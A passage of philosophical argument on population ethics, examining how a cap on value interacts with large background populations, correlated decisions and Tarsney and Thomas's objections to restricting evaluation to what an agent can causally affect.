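If the gambles are independent, it is very unlikely that more than one agent succeeds, and one success adds few people compared with the existing 10²⁰. If all the gambles depend on one shared fact, success adds 10²³ people, a thousand times the existing population, so the cap makes most of the added people worth very little. The agent therefore refuses to gamble on the shared fact, although she would accept if she counted only the effects of her own act.

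A defender of the cap could try to remove the background by evaluating only the part of the universe she can causally affect. This restriction would also exclude distant correlated agents, so it would answer both problems. Tarsney and Thomas object that the restriction abandons the idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. It can also make people with the same values work against each other.

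Suppose two people each want to maximize average welfare from their own time onwards. The first can create someone with a welfare of 0, who will die before the second chooses, or someone with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive then. The second can then create three people at 5 or one at 6. If the person at 0 has died, the second will create the one at 6, and the average from the first person's time onwards will be 3. If the person at −1 is alive, the second will create the three at 5, and that average will be 3.5. The first therefore creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

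The restriction wouldn't remove the whole background either. Few of our choices will noticeably change how many wild animals live well or badly over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹² of these animals are mammals. If the cap covers animals, a background of that size is enough for an agent to give up one sure extra life for a chance of little more than one in a trillion.
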